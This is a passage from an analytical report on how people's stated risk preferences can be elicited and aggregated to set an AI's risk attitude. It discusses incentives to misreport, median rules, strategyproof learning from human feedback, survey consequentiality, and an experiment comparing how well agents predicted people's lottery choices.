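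### What influence over the AI is worth

Suppose that the AI manages savings. Shares earn 5 percentage points a year more than a safe account on average, and their yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20%. A textbook formula then gives the best fraction of someone's savings to hold in shares as

0.05 / (r × 0.20²) = 1.25 / r.

A saver with r = 2 should hold 62.5% in shares. If her agent acts on r = 4, it holds only 31%.

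Let w be the fraction of the portfolio in shares. With r = 2, the portfolio is worth as much to her as a sure extra return of 0.05w − (0.20w)² a year, which is 1.56% for the portfolio she wants and 1.17% for the one she gets. The agent's excess caution therefore costs her about 0.39% a year, or $39 on savings of $10,000.

This loss can go into a formula like the one for the cost of lying:

cost of an AI that acts on a ≈ (s/2)(a − t)²,

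where t is the wanted attitude and s is the respondent's stake in the AI. A loss of $39 for a gap of 2 makes s about 20.

That figure is much less certain than the 0.45 for c. The same saver would lose about $156 if her agent acted on r = 1, because it would borrow money to hold 125% in shares. So an error of one point towards boldness costs four times as much as an error of two points towards caution, but the formula treats both directions alike. The stake also grows with the amount of money and the length of time. For savings of $200,000 over ten years, s would be about 4,000.

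A more basic difficulty is that coefficients from price lists are not on the same scale as the 2 and 4 in this example. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average coefficient of 0.33 for gains, in models that also let people weight probabilities unevenly. An agent that applied 0.33 to $10,000 of savings would borrow about $28,000 and put everything into shares. If its developers forbade borrowing, every coefficient up to 1.25 would produce the same portfolio, so a lie that stayed within that range would have no influence.

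Adjusting for the size of the sums doesn't solve the problem. Holt and Laury fitted a formula in which the risk coefficient rises with the amount of money at stake, from about 0.33 at $3.85 to 0.78 at $77. If the formula is extended to $10,000, far beyond the prizes they paid, the coefficient is 18, and the agent would keep 93% of the money in the safe account. Someone therefore has to decide how to turn a report into a portfolio, and that decision determines how much a respondent can gain by lying. The calculations below assume that one point on the price list moves the AI by one point and that s stays at 20.

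### The report that serves a respondent best

Take a shared AI that acts on the average of n reports. Other ways of combining reports create different incentives, which the next section covers. Ben chooses his report x to make his total loss as small as possible:

(c/2)(x − θ)² + (s/2)(a − t)², with a = (x + R)/n,

where R is the sum of everyone else's reports. Raising x slightly moves the average by only 1/n as much. At the best report, the extra cost of lying equals the extra gain from moving the AI:

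c(x − θ) = (s/n)(t − a).

Substituting for a and solving for x gives

x = (cθ + (s/n)(t − R/n)) / (c + s/n²).

It is easier to see what this means if a₀ stands for the average that would result if Ben told the truth. His distortion is then

x − θ = (s/n)(t − a₀) / (c + s/n²).

If a truthful report would already bring the AI to where he wants it, he has no reason to lie, however large his stake. Otherwise he exaggerates in the direction of t. He does not need to know the other reports, because only the average he expects matters in these formulas. If he has no idea what others will report and assumes they resemble him, a₀ is his own θ, and he will distort his answer only if he wants the AI to differ from him.

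Suppose the average would be 0.4 if Ben reported truthfully, but he wants it to be 0.9, a gap of 0.5. With c = 0.45 and s = 20, his distortion depends on the number of respondents as follows.

| Respondents | How far Ben's best report is from the truth |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |

With 1,000 respondents, the distortion is too small to matter. Ben gains about a hundredth of a cent from his best lie. A row in the middle of the price list covers a range of nearly 0.3, so fewer than one respondent in ten would be close enough to the edge of a range to change even one tick.

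In a group of ten, however, he exaggerates by about three times the change he wants, because the other nine reports dilute his own. The distortion is greatest with about seven respondents. It is smaller for someone who sets up a personal agent alone, because she has no other reports to offset and doesn't need to go beyond t.

The reassuring result for 1,000 respondents also depends on the small stake. If the AI will manage $200,000 of Ben's savings for ten years, s = 4,000 moves his best report 4.4 points from the truth, well past the end of the list. A researcher who wants to rely on having many respondents should therefore do this calculation with the amounts the AI will actually handle.

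### People who care about the other users

So far Ben has thought only of his own money. Now suppose that the 1,000 respondents set the AI for a million users, each with $10,000 in savings, and that Ben gives every user's interests a weight of 0.001. In other words, he would pay a tenth of a cent to get a stranger a dollar. His stake becomes 20 × 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 20,000, and his own savings hardly count. With the same gap of 0.5,

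x − θ = 20 × 0.5 / (0.45 + 0.02) ≈ 21.

The list stops at about 1.4, so Ben ticks the safer option in every row from 1 to 9. If he is risk neutral, this costs him 42 cents and raises the average by about 0.0014. Each user gains about 1.4 cents, for a total of $14,000. At a weight of 0.001, that total is worth $14 to Ben, more than thirty times what the lie costs him. Even a weight of about 0.00001 would make him change his answer by a whole row.

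Ben's report still counts for one part in a thousand, but it now affects a million people he cares about slightly. The distortion depends on the number of users per respondent, here 1,000. If all million users filled in a sheet, the ratio would be one, and Ben's distortion would fall back to about 0.02. The design most exposed to this motive is therefore a small panel that represents a large population, which researchers may choose because it is cheap.

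In 2007 the economist Aaron Edlin, the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Noah Kaplan made a similar argument about voting. The chance that one vote decides an election falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters. But a better government benefits everyone, so its total value rises with the population. For a voter who cares even a little about other people, the two effects roughly cancel, and voting can be worth the effort even in a large country. The comparison isn't exact, because a vote usually has no effect and occasionally decides the election, whereas each report moves an average slightly. A voter can also help others by honestly choosing the better candidate, while Ben has to misstate his own attitude.

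Concern for others does not always lead to lying. If Ben thinks that the users know their own minds and that the sample represents them, he will want the AI to act on the truthful average, so he has no reason to lie. He has a motive to lie only if he thinks the reported average will be wrong for the users, perhaps because he believes that people are too reckless with their savings or that other respondents will exaggerate. If respondents lie in opposite directions, their lies may roughly cancel out, so the AI could still act well even though many of the individual answers are useless as measurements of risk attitudes.

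The model also leaves out any dislike of lying. If Ben would need more than about $14 to lie outright in a study, he will tell the truth. The model assumes, too, that he calculates his best report, which few people will do. But a respondent who thinks "this is my chance to make the AI careful" would choose the same end of the list without arithmetic.

### When higher pay helps, and what it costs

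If attitudes to risk stay the same, multiplying every prize by the same factor also multiplies c, the cost of a false answer, by that factor. A risk-neutral person who answers truthfully earns $2.43 on average from Holt and Laury's original list and $48.55 when the prizes are twenty times larger. Holt and Laury's actual payments were consistent with this. Including other tasks in the session, people earned $25.74 on average if they saw the twentyfold prizes only as hypothetical and $67.99 if they saw them only as real.

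Higher pay is most useful when the group is small enough for self-interest to matter and the stakes are modest. With 100 respondents and s = 20, making the prizes five times larger would cut Ben's distortion from 0.22 to 0.04. Total payments would rise from about $240 to about $1,200. With 1,000 respondents there is almost no distortion to correct, so the extra money would be wasted.

Twentyfold prizes do little to offset concern for a million users, since Ben's best report would still be 1.1 points from the truth. To reduce the distortion to 0.1 points, the researcher would need prizes about 220 times the original, with a top prize of about $855 and payments of about $540,000 for 1,000 people. Paying only one respondent in twenty, at twenty times the prizes, costs no more than the original list. But it leaves the average cost of a lie unchanged, because a false answer on one row would then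 cost Ben $3.50 only one time in 200.

A cheaper approach is to lower the chance that the AI will use the answers. If respondents know this chance is only one in twenty, their incentive to influence the AI falls as much as it would if they were paid twenty times as much. The drawback is that the developers usually won't be able to use the answers.

Larger prizes can also change the attitude the researcher is trying to measure. Holt and Laury found this in 2002, but most of their respondents had seen the low prizes before the high ones. In a comment on the paper, Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) separated the effect of prize size from the effect of order, using 178 people at the University of South Carolina. The average risk-aversion coefficient was 0.37 with the original prizes, 0.57 for people who saw only prizes ten times larger, and 0.74 for those who saw the larger prizes second.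 Prize size accounted for a little over half of the apparent rise, and order for the rest.

Holt and Laury responded with new data from students who each filled in only one list. With real money, making the prizes twenty times larger raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7. With hypothetical money, the average rose only from 5.6 to 5.7. Both teams therefore agree that real stakes matter on this task. The order effect alone, 0.17, is about eight times the distortion the model predicts for a self-interested respondent among a thousand, so a carelessly designed list can distort answers more than a small motive to lie.

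Higher stakes don't necessarily make people's choices easier to summarise with one coefficient either. For *How Real is Hypothetical?* (2024), Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues gave students in Nairobi the pair of choices that Allais devised, with top prizes of about $4 or $400. The larger sum was four or five months' income for a typical participant. Departures from expected utility became more common as the stakes rose. Choices with hypothetical high stakes also predicted choices with real high stakes better than choices with real low stakes did. Holt and Laury's respondents, by contrast, treated large hypothetical prizes much like small real ones. The two studies used different questions and very different sums, so neither settles which method would best predict how someone wants an AI to handle her savings.

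Paying people for their choices may make little difference to their answers at ordinary stakes. In *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments*, Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2022) gave four standard tasks to 1,480 private investors, professional investors and students. Some received only a fixed fee, while others could also earn money from one of their choices. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the average answers did not differ significantly. Both exceptions were on Holt and Laury's task, where students and professional investors were slightly more risk averse when they could earn money from their choices.

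A researcher could save money by paying everyone a flat fee, which may be reasonable when the answers affect nothing else. But a flat fee makes c zero, so if an AI will use the answers, the formula for the best report becomes x = nt − R. Apart from any dislike of lying, Ben then has no reason to stay near the truth, and he will report whatever brings the average to t. With 1,000 respondents and a gap of 0.5, he would have to move his report by 500 points, so he goes to the end of the scale even if he cares only about his own $10,000.

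## Asking many people to set the risk attitude of one shared AI

Ben chooses the end of the scale because the AI acts on the average of the reports, and a more extreme report always moves the average further. A different way of combining reports can remove this incentive to exaggerate, but the researcher must first decide what people should report.

### Their own attitude or their wish for everyone

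A truthful answer to "Which of these gambles would you take?" gives Ben's own risk attitude, θ, while a truthful answer to "How cautious should this system be?" gives the attitude he wants the AI to have, t. Ben is risk neutral and keeps his savings in shares because he can afford a bad year, but many of the AI's users can't. He may also worry that a shared AI makes the same bet for everybody. When a million people pick their own risks, some lose while others gain, but if one system picks the same shares for them all, they all lose in the same month. He could therefore take the riskier gamble himself and still want the AI to act on a coefficient of 0.6.

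If the researcher hands Ben a price list and says that the AI will use it, Ben may answer with the risk attitude he wants the AI to have, even though the form asks about his own. He ticks the safer option in rows 5 and 6, so his answers imply a risk-aversion coefficient between 0.41 and 0.68. That range may be a good guide to what he wants from the AI, but it is wrong as a measurement of his own risk attitude.

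Research on choices for other people doesn't give a constant that researchers can add to θ to get t. A 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaidi Wu found that people take slightly more risk for others than for themselves, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. But in a 2009 experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson, some people played a coordination game more safely when their choice also determined a partner's earnings. Choosing for one other person also differs from setting a policy for a million strangers.

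It is safer to ask both questions and tell respondents that the AI will use only the answer about policy. The price list then affects only their earnings, so the usual payment rule works. No payment rule can reward truthful answers to the policy question, because the researcher cannot check whether Ben really wants 0.6. Whether he answers that question truthfully depends on how the developers combine the answers.

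### The average and the median

Suppose five people want a shared AI to act on coefficients of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.3, and nobody pays them for their reports. If all five are truthful, the average is 0.5. The person who wants 0.6 can get it by reporting 1.1. The others can exaggerate too, and once everyone does, the outcome depends on where the answer scale ends. The table shows the reports at which nobody can do better by changing only their own report.

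| Coefficient wanted | Report on a scale from −1 to 1.5 | Report on a scale from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **0.6** |

The same five people get a noticeably more cautious AI on the second scale, although what they want has not changed. The reports are also nearly useless as evidence of what people want. On the first scale, the person who wants 0.4 has to report 1.0 to keep the average at 0.4.

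If the developers use the median, the middle report, the AI acts on 0.4. The person who wants 0.6 can't raise the median by reporting 1.1, or 100, because her report is already above the middle. If she reports less than 0.4, the median falls and she is worse off. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the people who want 0 and 0.2, and the person who wants 0.4 already has it. The median is strategyproof here, meaning no one can gain by a false report, whatever the others report.

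This depends on a condition called single-peakedness. Each person must have one favourite coefficient and, on either side of it, must like the result less the further the AI's coefficient is from that favourite. She may still mind excess boldness more than excess caution, as the saver in the last section did.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules are strategyproof when everyone's preferences have this shape. He considered rules that use only people's favourites, treat all respondents alike and never pick a point that everyone would want to move in the same direction. With n respondents, every strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of their n reports combined with n − 1 fixed numbers, called phantom voters. For the five people above, the developers would add four phantoms. Two very low and two very high phantoms cancel out and leave the ordinary median. One very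 low and three very high phantoms make the AI act on the second most cautious report, 0.6. Developers can therefore build in extra caution without giving anyone a reason to lie, as long as they fix the phantoms before they see the reports.

Single-peakedness can fail, for example if the person who wants 1.3 is saving for a deposit on a house. Her first choice is a very cautious AI that protects what she has. If she can't have that, she would like a bold one that might get her the deposit. She least wants something in between, which would risk her money without much chance of reaching her goal. If she prefers 0.2 to 0.4, she gains by pretending to want 0, because that lowers the median from 0.4 to 0.2.

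The condition is also harder to meet when the AI has several risk attitudes, such as one for savings and another for medical advice. Taking a separate median for each still works if what a person wants in one area doesn't depend on what the AI does in the other. It may not work for someone who would accept an AI that takes risks with savings only if it also gives cautious medical advice.

If the researcher feeds price lists to the AI anyway, using the median keeps people from exaggerating beyond what they want from the AI, but it doesn't stop them from misreporting their own risk attitudes. A report beyond t costs Ben some of his study payment and never brings the AI closer to what he wants, so his best report lies somewhere between θ and t. In the earlier example with a million users, the average gave Ben a reason to overstate his coefficient by 21 points. A median would give him no reason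 to report more than the 0.9 he wants, but he is risk neutral, so 0.9 would still badly misrepresent his own attitude.

### What the median leaves out

The median depends on how many people are on each side of it, regardless of how much they care. When stakes are equal, this usually matters little. With the earlier loss formula and s = 20, the five people together lose $10.50 a year if the AI acts on the median of 0.4, and $10.00 if it acts on the average of 0.5, which gives the lowest possible total.

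Suppose the person who wants 1.3 has savings of $100,000 while the others still have $10,000 each. The median stays at 0.4, but the total loss rises to about $83, nearly all of it hers. A coefficient of about 1.0 would reduce the total to $31. The developers can't fix this by asking people how strongly they feel, since everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. They could weight each report by the person's savings, if they can see the accounts themselves. A weighted median is still strategyproof, but here the large saver outweighs the other four combined, so she gets the 1.3 she wants and the total loss is $42. Whether people with more savings should have more influence over the shared AI is a political question.

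### Learning from comparisons

Developers seldom ask people for a coefficient and more often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people called labelers compare pairs of AI outputs, and the developers fit a preference model to their answers and use it to train the AI. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied what happens when labelers use their answers to steer the AI.

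In their model, each labeler gives a weight to every relevant feature of the AI's behaviour, and the value of an output to her is the weighted sum of its features. If two outputs have values v and v′ to her, she picks the first with probability eᵛ / (eᵛ + eᵛ′). The developers want the AI with the highest average value across all labelers. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can expect a better AI for herself by answering according to weights other than her true ones, whatever data the other labelers provide.

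Existing methods fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, plans are scored on two features, which could be expected gain and safety. One labeler cares only about gain and the other only about safety. Plan A scores 0.5 on both features, while Plan B scores 0.75 on gain and 0 on safety. If both labelers are truthful, Plan A's total value is 1 and Plan B's is 0.75, so the AI chooses A. If the first labeler instead pretends to dislike safety as much as he likes gain, Plan A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the AI switches to B. His value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other labeler's falls from 0.5 to 0.

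Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under one recent method, a single dishonest labeler can in the worst case make the AI almost worthless to the group. The labeler does this by claiming strong views on a feature nobody cares about.

Their main negative result is that any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average value, where k is the number of labelers. For 100 labelers, that is 1%. The proof treats training as an election in which the AI's possible behaviours are the candidates. By a theorem of Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, a voting rule that is strategyproof for all possible preferences must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed candidates. Moulin's median avoids this restriction because it assumes single-peaked preferences, which rules out most of the preferences that cause the problem. The 1% figure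 is also a worst case, so it gives little evidence of how such a method would do with ordinary labelers.

To avoid the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie and make an extra assumption about what the AI can do. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each labeler, estimate the weights that best explain her answers, along with a range of other weights that the data can't rule out.
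2. Take the median weight for each feature across labelers, for every combination of weights within those ranges.
3. Score each possible AI by the lowest value it has under any of these medians, and choose the AI with the highest score.

If each labeler makes n comparisons, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons have to cover every behaviour the AI might adopt, because a liar could push it towards any of them. Ordinary guarantees for this kind of training need good data only about the best behaviour.

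The AI's shortfall from the best possible average is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where d is the number of features. (This leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour.) The first part falls as labelers join, but the second rises. To keep the second part constant when the number of labelers doubles, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons, which is eight times as much work in total.

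The first part also shrinks only if the median weight approaches the average as the group grows. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers put a weight of −0.1 on caution and the other 40 put a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, in favour of caution, but the median is −0.1. A thousand people in the same proportions would give the same result, so a larger group doesn't necessarily make the median reflect how strongly people feel.

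The extra assumption, that the AI can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others, is a more serious obstacle for risk. An investor can't do that with gain and safety, since beyond some point a higher expected return means more risk. If the only question is how cautious the AI should be, asking each person for one number and taking the median is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee.

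### Yes-or-no questions with consequences

Few people know whether they want an AI's risk attitude set to 0.4 or 0.6, but most could say whether it should be allowed to put more than half of anyone's savings into shares. Environmental economists have long experience with such questions, because governments use surveys to find out whether the public would pay for cleaner water or protected land.

The theory they use comes largely from Richard Carson and Theodore Groves. In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011), a commentary on their earlier work, Carson and Groves call a question consequential if the respondent cares about a decision and believes that her answer may influence it. If either condition is missing, every answer leaves her equally well off, and standard economic theory can't predict which one she will give. She might tell the truth, guess or say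 what she thinks the interviewer wants to hear. A survey about an imaginary AI therefore removes the motive to lie but gives her no motive to be truthful. The answers may still be good, as the unpaid choices in Hackethal and colleagues' study mostly were, but that depends on respondents' habits or goodwill.

A single yes-or-no question can do better. Suppose Ana would rather have the 50% limit on shares, and that it is worth $20 a year to her. If a yes from her makes the limit 0.1 percentage points more likely, a false no costs her 2 cents on average. In general, the change in her expected utility from a false answer is

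(chance of the limit if she lies − chance if she is truthful) × (utility with the limit − utility without it).

For someone who wants the limit, the first bracket is negative or zero and the second is positive, so the lie never helps. For someone who opposes it, both signs are reversed. Nothing in this depends on how other people vote. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, give this proof and list four conditions for it:

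- respondents care about the outcome;
- the authority can make them pay for what they vote for;
- they vote yes or no on a single proposal, which the authority will either adopt exactly as described or drop;
- more yes votes never make adoption less likely.

For a limit on an AI, the second condition means that users can't opt out. If Ana could switch the limit off later, a yes vote would just give her another option, and she might vote for a cautious setting that she never intends to use. Carson and Groves use the same argument to explain why surveys overestimate sales of new products: people say they would buy something so that a company will offer it, and then decide whether they want it.

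The third condition fails if the developers treat a yes as a general vote for caution and then set the limit at 30%. Ana may want a 50% limit but prefer no limit to a 30% one, so her best answer would be no.

It also fails if the ballot has a third option. Suppose Ana likes a strict limit best, no limit second and a loose limit least, perhaps because a loose limit would give users false confidence. If she expects few others to support the strict limit, she should vote for no limit to keep out the loose one. Her best vote depends on how she expects others to vote, which it didn't when there were only two options.

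A yes-or-no vote reveals very little about each respondent, so researchers often show different people different amounts and estimate a curve from the answers. This can again give people a reason to answer untruthfully. Suppose Ana's ideal limit is 45%, but she expects the curve to lead the developers to 30%. If a researcher asks her whether the limit should be stricter than 50%, the truthful answer is yes. But a yes would make the estimate even stricter, so she gains by saying no. Asking everyone for their ideal limit and taking the median avoids this, but that question is harder to answer.

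### Paying people and setting policy at the same time

Vossler and colleagues also consider studies in which people's choices both determine their payment and inform policy, such as a study that pays people for choices between gambles and uses those choices to steer an AI. They find that truthful answers then require at least one of three further conditions: the paid choice and the policy are identical, respondents believe their answers won't affect the policy, or respondents believe their answers have no direct payoff. A price list with a top prize of $3.85 isn't identical to a policy for investing savings, so if respondents expect both consequences, the theory doesn't guarantee truthful answers. The data may still be good enough if the direct payoff matters much more to respondents than the distant policy.

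Their field experiment gives some support to this hope. In Quebec City, 220 people each voted on 12 projects to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of C$10 to C$75. In three of the four groups, one project could go ahead, and everyone in the session would then pay for it. The fourth group knew only that a government agency would receive the results, as it would for the other three. In the three paying groups, people who expected more influence on policy didn't vote detectably differently, which suggests that the money mattered more to them than influencing policy. But people who expect an AI to manage their savings may care far more about it than about trees. Vossler and colleagues also warn that strategic answers may be more common on hotly debated topics, and AI may well be one.

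In the fourth group, the average value of a mid-sized project was C$60, compared with C$45 in the group with the clearest payment rule. The difference seemed to come from people who doubted that their answers would count. Among the 30 of 55 who expected at least moderate influence, the values did not differ significantly from those in the paying groups, but a test with 30 people can easily miss a sizable difference.

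One of the paying groups voted without knowing how the researchers would use the votes. A quarter of its members said they had considered how others might vote, compared with only one person in the fourth group. Researchers who combine payment with policy should therefore explain the rule for using the votes before people answer.

### Asking respondents whether their answers count

Results like these have encouraged researchers to ask people whether they think a survey will influence policy, and to rely mainly on those who say yes. Lloyd-Smith, Adamowicz and Dupont (2019), in *Incorporating Stated Consequentiality Questions in Stated Preference Research*, found that responses to this question depend heavily on whether it comes before or after the vote, which makes them a poor basis for deciding whose answers to keep. They analysed the votes of 757 people in Alberta on a tax-funded programme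 to reduce how often communities have to boil their water. Half were asked about influence before voting, and 13.3% of them said that policymakers would ignore the results, compared with 22.3% of the half asked afterwards.

The preference may also cause the belief, since someone who likes the programme may be more inclined to think the government will listen. In a simple analysis, people who expected some influence would pay about $118 a year for a large programme, while the others would pay no measurable amount. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues then used the random order of the questions to separate the effect of belief from its causes. The estimate for people who expected influence fell to about $19, and belief no longer had a significant effect on votes. Belief may still matter, because question order changed the beliefs of only a small share of people, which makes the method imprecise. But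 the difference between believers and doubters in an ordinary survey could be mostly due to something other than belief itself.

Other studies have produced conflicting results. In *What Are the Consequences of Consequentiality?*, Herriges, Kling and colleagues tested the theory in 2010 with a survey about lakes in Iowa. Half of the respondents received a letter from an official saying that the government would use the results. The letter strengthened people's belief in their influence. As the theory predicts, those who saw any chance of influence gave similar values, however large they thought that chance was. But Lloyd-Smith and colleagues found no such effect on belief when they named the government agencies involved in their survey. Studies also disagree on whether people with stronger beliefs in their influence are willing to pay more or less. They were willing to pay less in *Policy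 Consequentiality in Tourism Discrete Choice Experiments*, a survey of 927 French residents by Voltaire, Boto-García and Leplat, whereas the simple analysis in Alberta showed the opposite.

A single question about influence can also miss whether people expect the result to affect them. Groothuis, Mohr and colleagues (2015), in *Payment and Policy Consequentiality in Contingent Valuation*, distinguish the belief that a survey will affect policy from the belief that one will have to pay. Ana might be certain that the developers will adopt the 50% limit but also certain that she will find a way around it.

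A researcher can get around these difficulties by giving people's answers a real chance of influencing the outcome and telling them what that chance is. In *Consequentiality*, Carson, Groves and List (2014) derived tests to distinguish people who always answer truthfully from people who do so only when it serves them. Carson and Groves describe a 2004 experiment by the same three economists and Mark Machina, in which respondents knew the chance that their vote would be binding. The same share voted yes at every chance above zero, and a larger share voted yes when the chance was zero. The answers changed when the experimenters openly linked the vote to a second decision, so at least some people were not just telling the truth out of habit. Developers of a shared AI could commit to a stated chance, say one in five, of adopting the result of a vote, and draw the lot in public.

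## Asking one person in order to set up that person's own agent

When the AI is a personal agent, Ana has no other respondents to outweigh and no other users to think about. She answers some questions, the agent adopts her answers, and she bears the consequences. The simplest example is an agent that invests her savings in funds open to anyone. Its actions affect only her, and nobody changes their behaviour in response.

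### When the study and the agent both reward the truth

If Ana wants the agent to take exactly the risks that she would take, her wanted attitude t equals her true attitude θ. The agent acts directly on her report x, so a false report costs her

(c/2)(x − θ)² + (s/2)(x − θ)².

Both parts are zero when she tells the truth; otherwise, the second is usually much larger. With the earlier values of c = 0.45 for Holt and Laury's price list and s = 20 for savings of $10,000, a report that is half a point too low costs her about 6 cents in the study and $2.50 a year through the agent. With savings of $200,000, she loses about $500 through the agent over ten years.

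A researcher could therefore pay Ana a flat fee, because her best report would still be θ. With a shared AI, a flat fee leads people to report the ends of the scale. Some study payment may still be worth keeping, because the agent motivates only people who believe they will use it.

The argument doesn't depend on these formulas. An agent that knows Ana's preferences chooses whatever she would have chosen from each set of options. An agent with a false description chooses from the same options, so it can't do better for her. This assumes that the agent takes her answers at face value, that they describe her well enough for the choices it will face, that they don't change which options come up, and that she wants an agent like herself. If any of these assumptions fails, a false report may serve her better.

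### The agent's later choices as paid outcomes

The theorem of Azrieli and colleagues, which is about payments in experiments, helps show how much the answers have to reveal. Applying it to AI agents is this report's own inference from their work.

We can treat the agent's later choice as one more prize that Ana's answers can win for her. A die roll determines which question pays in the study, and later events determine which menu of options the agent faces. Truthful answers are best for every possible ranking of the options only if the agent always takes the option that her answers identify as her favourite. In the theorem's terms, each menu must be a surely identified set.

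Suppose the agent will choose among a cautious, a balanced and a bold fund, and Ana has compared all three pairs. Her answers show which fund is her favourite, and which of the other two she prefers if any one closes. With ten funds, comparing every pair takes 45 questions. Asking her to pick her favourite from all ten takes only one, but her answer wouldn't show which fund the agent should choose if that one closed.

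If an eleventh fund opens, the agent has to extrapolate, and the guarantee no longer holds. For example, someone might prefer $5 for sure to an 80% chance of $7, but also prefer a 20% chance of $7 to a 25% chance of $5. The researcher asks her only about the first pair, and the agent fits a risk coefficient to her answer. In both pairs, the options are equally attractive at a coefficient of about 0.34. If she truthfully takes the $5, the agent infers a higher coefficient and later picks the 25% chance of $5, which she doesn't want. If she falsely takes the 80% chance of $7, the agent later picks the 20% chance of $7, which she prefers. Lying is worthwhile if the later choice matters more to her, for instance because it involves a hundred times as much money.

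Asking about the second pair as well would remove the problem. If the developers can't foresee the options, they can have the agent refer unfamiliar choices back to its user. Extrapolation is also safe for people whose choices follow the model the agent uses, but then the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is.

Marketing researchers face a similar difficulty in conjoint analysis, where they ask people about many versions of a product to infer how much each feature is worth to them. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) presents a payment rule that requires only one real version of the product. Truth-telling is an equilibrium under this rule, so nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is truthful. In a test with iPod packages, the mechanism predicted purchases substantially better than a standard procedure did. Its guarantee is weaker than one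 that makes the truth the best answer on every roll of a die, but the test suggests that answers can be useful even if the researcher can't carry out every choice.

The theorem also assumes that Ana receives a single object, while a real user keeps both her study prize and whatever the agent earns. The wealth effects that Healy describes could therefore return, but winning $3.85 is unlikely to change how Ana wants to invest $10,000.

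An agent that keeps learning can cause more trouble, because its user's answers may change what it offers next. Echenique and Prasad describe a subject who places two bets, knowing that the experimenter will choose one at random and pay only that one. In the first round, he picks one of two events, and his budget buys a bet that pays $1 if that event happens. Betting on the same event is more expensive in the second round, when his budget buys either a bet that pays 75 cents if that event happens or one that pays $1.50 if the other does.

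If he thinks the events have chances of 70% and 30%, betting on the likelier one both times earns him about 61 cents on average. If he bets on the less likely one first, he can then bet on the likelier one at the better price, and his average rises to about 68 cents. An agent that uses each answer to decide which investments to show next could give its user a similar incentive to answer untruthfully. The developers can avoid this by setting the list of investments before she answers.

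### How well people's reports guided their agents

Ellis and Huang's experiment comes close to the favourable case, because each agent acted for one person and its choices affected nobody else. The agents also had to extrapolate, because they never faced exactly the same set of choices they had learned from.

Ellis and Huang determined each respondent's bonus by first drawing one of four sets of choices in the 13 new lottery pairs. The sets came from the agent that had the earlier choices, the agent that had the prompt, whichever agent the respondent had picked, and the respondent. Ellis and Huang then drew one of the 13 decisions in that set and played out the chosen lottery.

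Respondents' choices therefore controlled the bonus half the time if they picked the agent that had those choices. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose prompts contained no useful information and 23 who had pasted text into them, which left 267. Respondents earned $12 on average, including a $5 fee.

The table shows how often various predictions matched respondents' own choices in the new pairs.

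| What the prediction used | Match rate |
|---|---|
| No information about the respondent | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The respondent's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices, read by Claude | 74% |
| All 13 choices, in a standard model with one risk coefficient | 75% |

Claude was right about two times in three when it knew nothing about a person. Adding the prompt raised this by six percentage points, and adding the choices raised it by nine. Part of this success came from easy questions, in which one lottery was clearly better. The agent with the choices matched 99% of answers to these questions, and the agent with the prompt matched 95%. On the other questions, the match rates were between 66% and 70%.

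Both agents did worse for people whose choices departed from expected utility. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such departures in each person's first 13 choices. Each departure was associated with a match rate about 2.6 points lower for the agent given the choices and 4.1 points lower for the agent given the prompt. Someone with unusual preferences may need to explain more, but the prompts people wrote averaged only 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's.

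People also had trouble telling which report described them better. The choices guided an agent better for 46% of respondents, the prompt did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56% picked the better agent, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.133). Since 82% chose an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, their mistakes came mostly from wrong expectations rather than careless picking.

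Inaccurate reports can therefore be a serious problem even when people have every reason to be accurate. But the experiment doesn't measure deliberate misreporting, because no comparison group answered the same questions without an agent to guide. A mismatch could mean that the respondent changed her mind, wrote a poor prompt or saw something different in the new lotteries, or that Claude misread her. She might also have wanted an agent that took more risk than she did, in which case her report would have lowered the match rate even though it was what she intended.

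### Agents that pull a report towards the average

A single price list measures a person's attitude imprecisely, and an unusual result is often partly a fluke. Developers may therefore have the agent act on a mixture of the user's report and the population average. Suppose the average coefficient is 0.5 and the agent gives the report a weight of 0.6, so that it acts on

a = 0.6x + 0.4 × 0.5.

Clara knows that her true attitude is 0.2, and she wants the agent to match it. If she reports 0.2, the agent acts on 0.32, which is too cautious for her. If she reports 0, it acts on exactly 0.2. Paying her for her choices hardly changes her best report, which is 0.01 with c = 0.45 and s = 20.

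This assumes that Clara is certain about her own attitude. If she has just worked it out from a few choices between gambles, she may also suspect that 0.2 is partly a fluke. Suppose she agrees that her result deserves a weight of 0.6 and the population average a weight of 0.4. Her best guess about herself is then 0.32, which is what the agent acts on if she reports 0.2. Exaggerating would now make the agent bolder than she wants, so the pull towards the average helps her.

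Her best report therefore depends on how much she trusts her result compared with how much the agent does. If she gives it a weight of v and the agent gives it 0.6, her best report, leaving out the study payment, is

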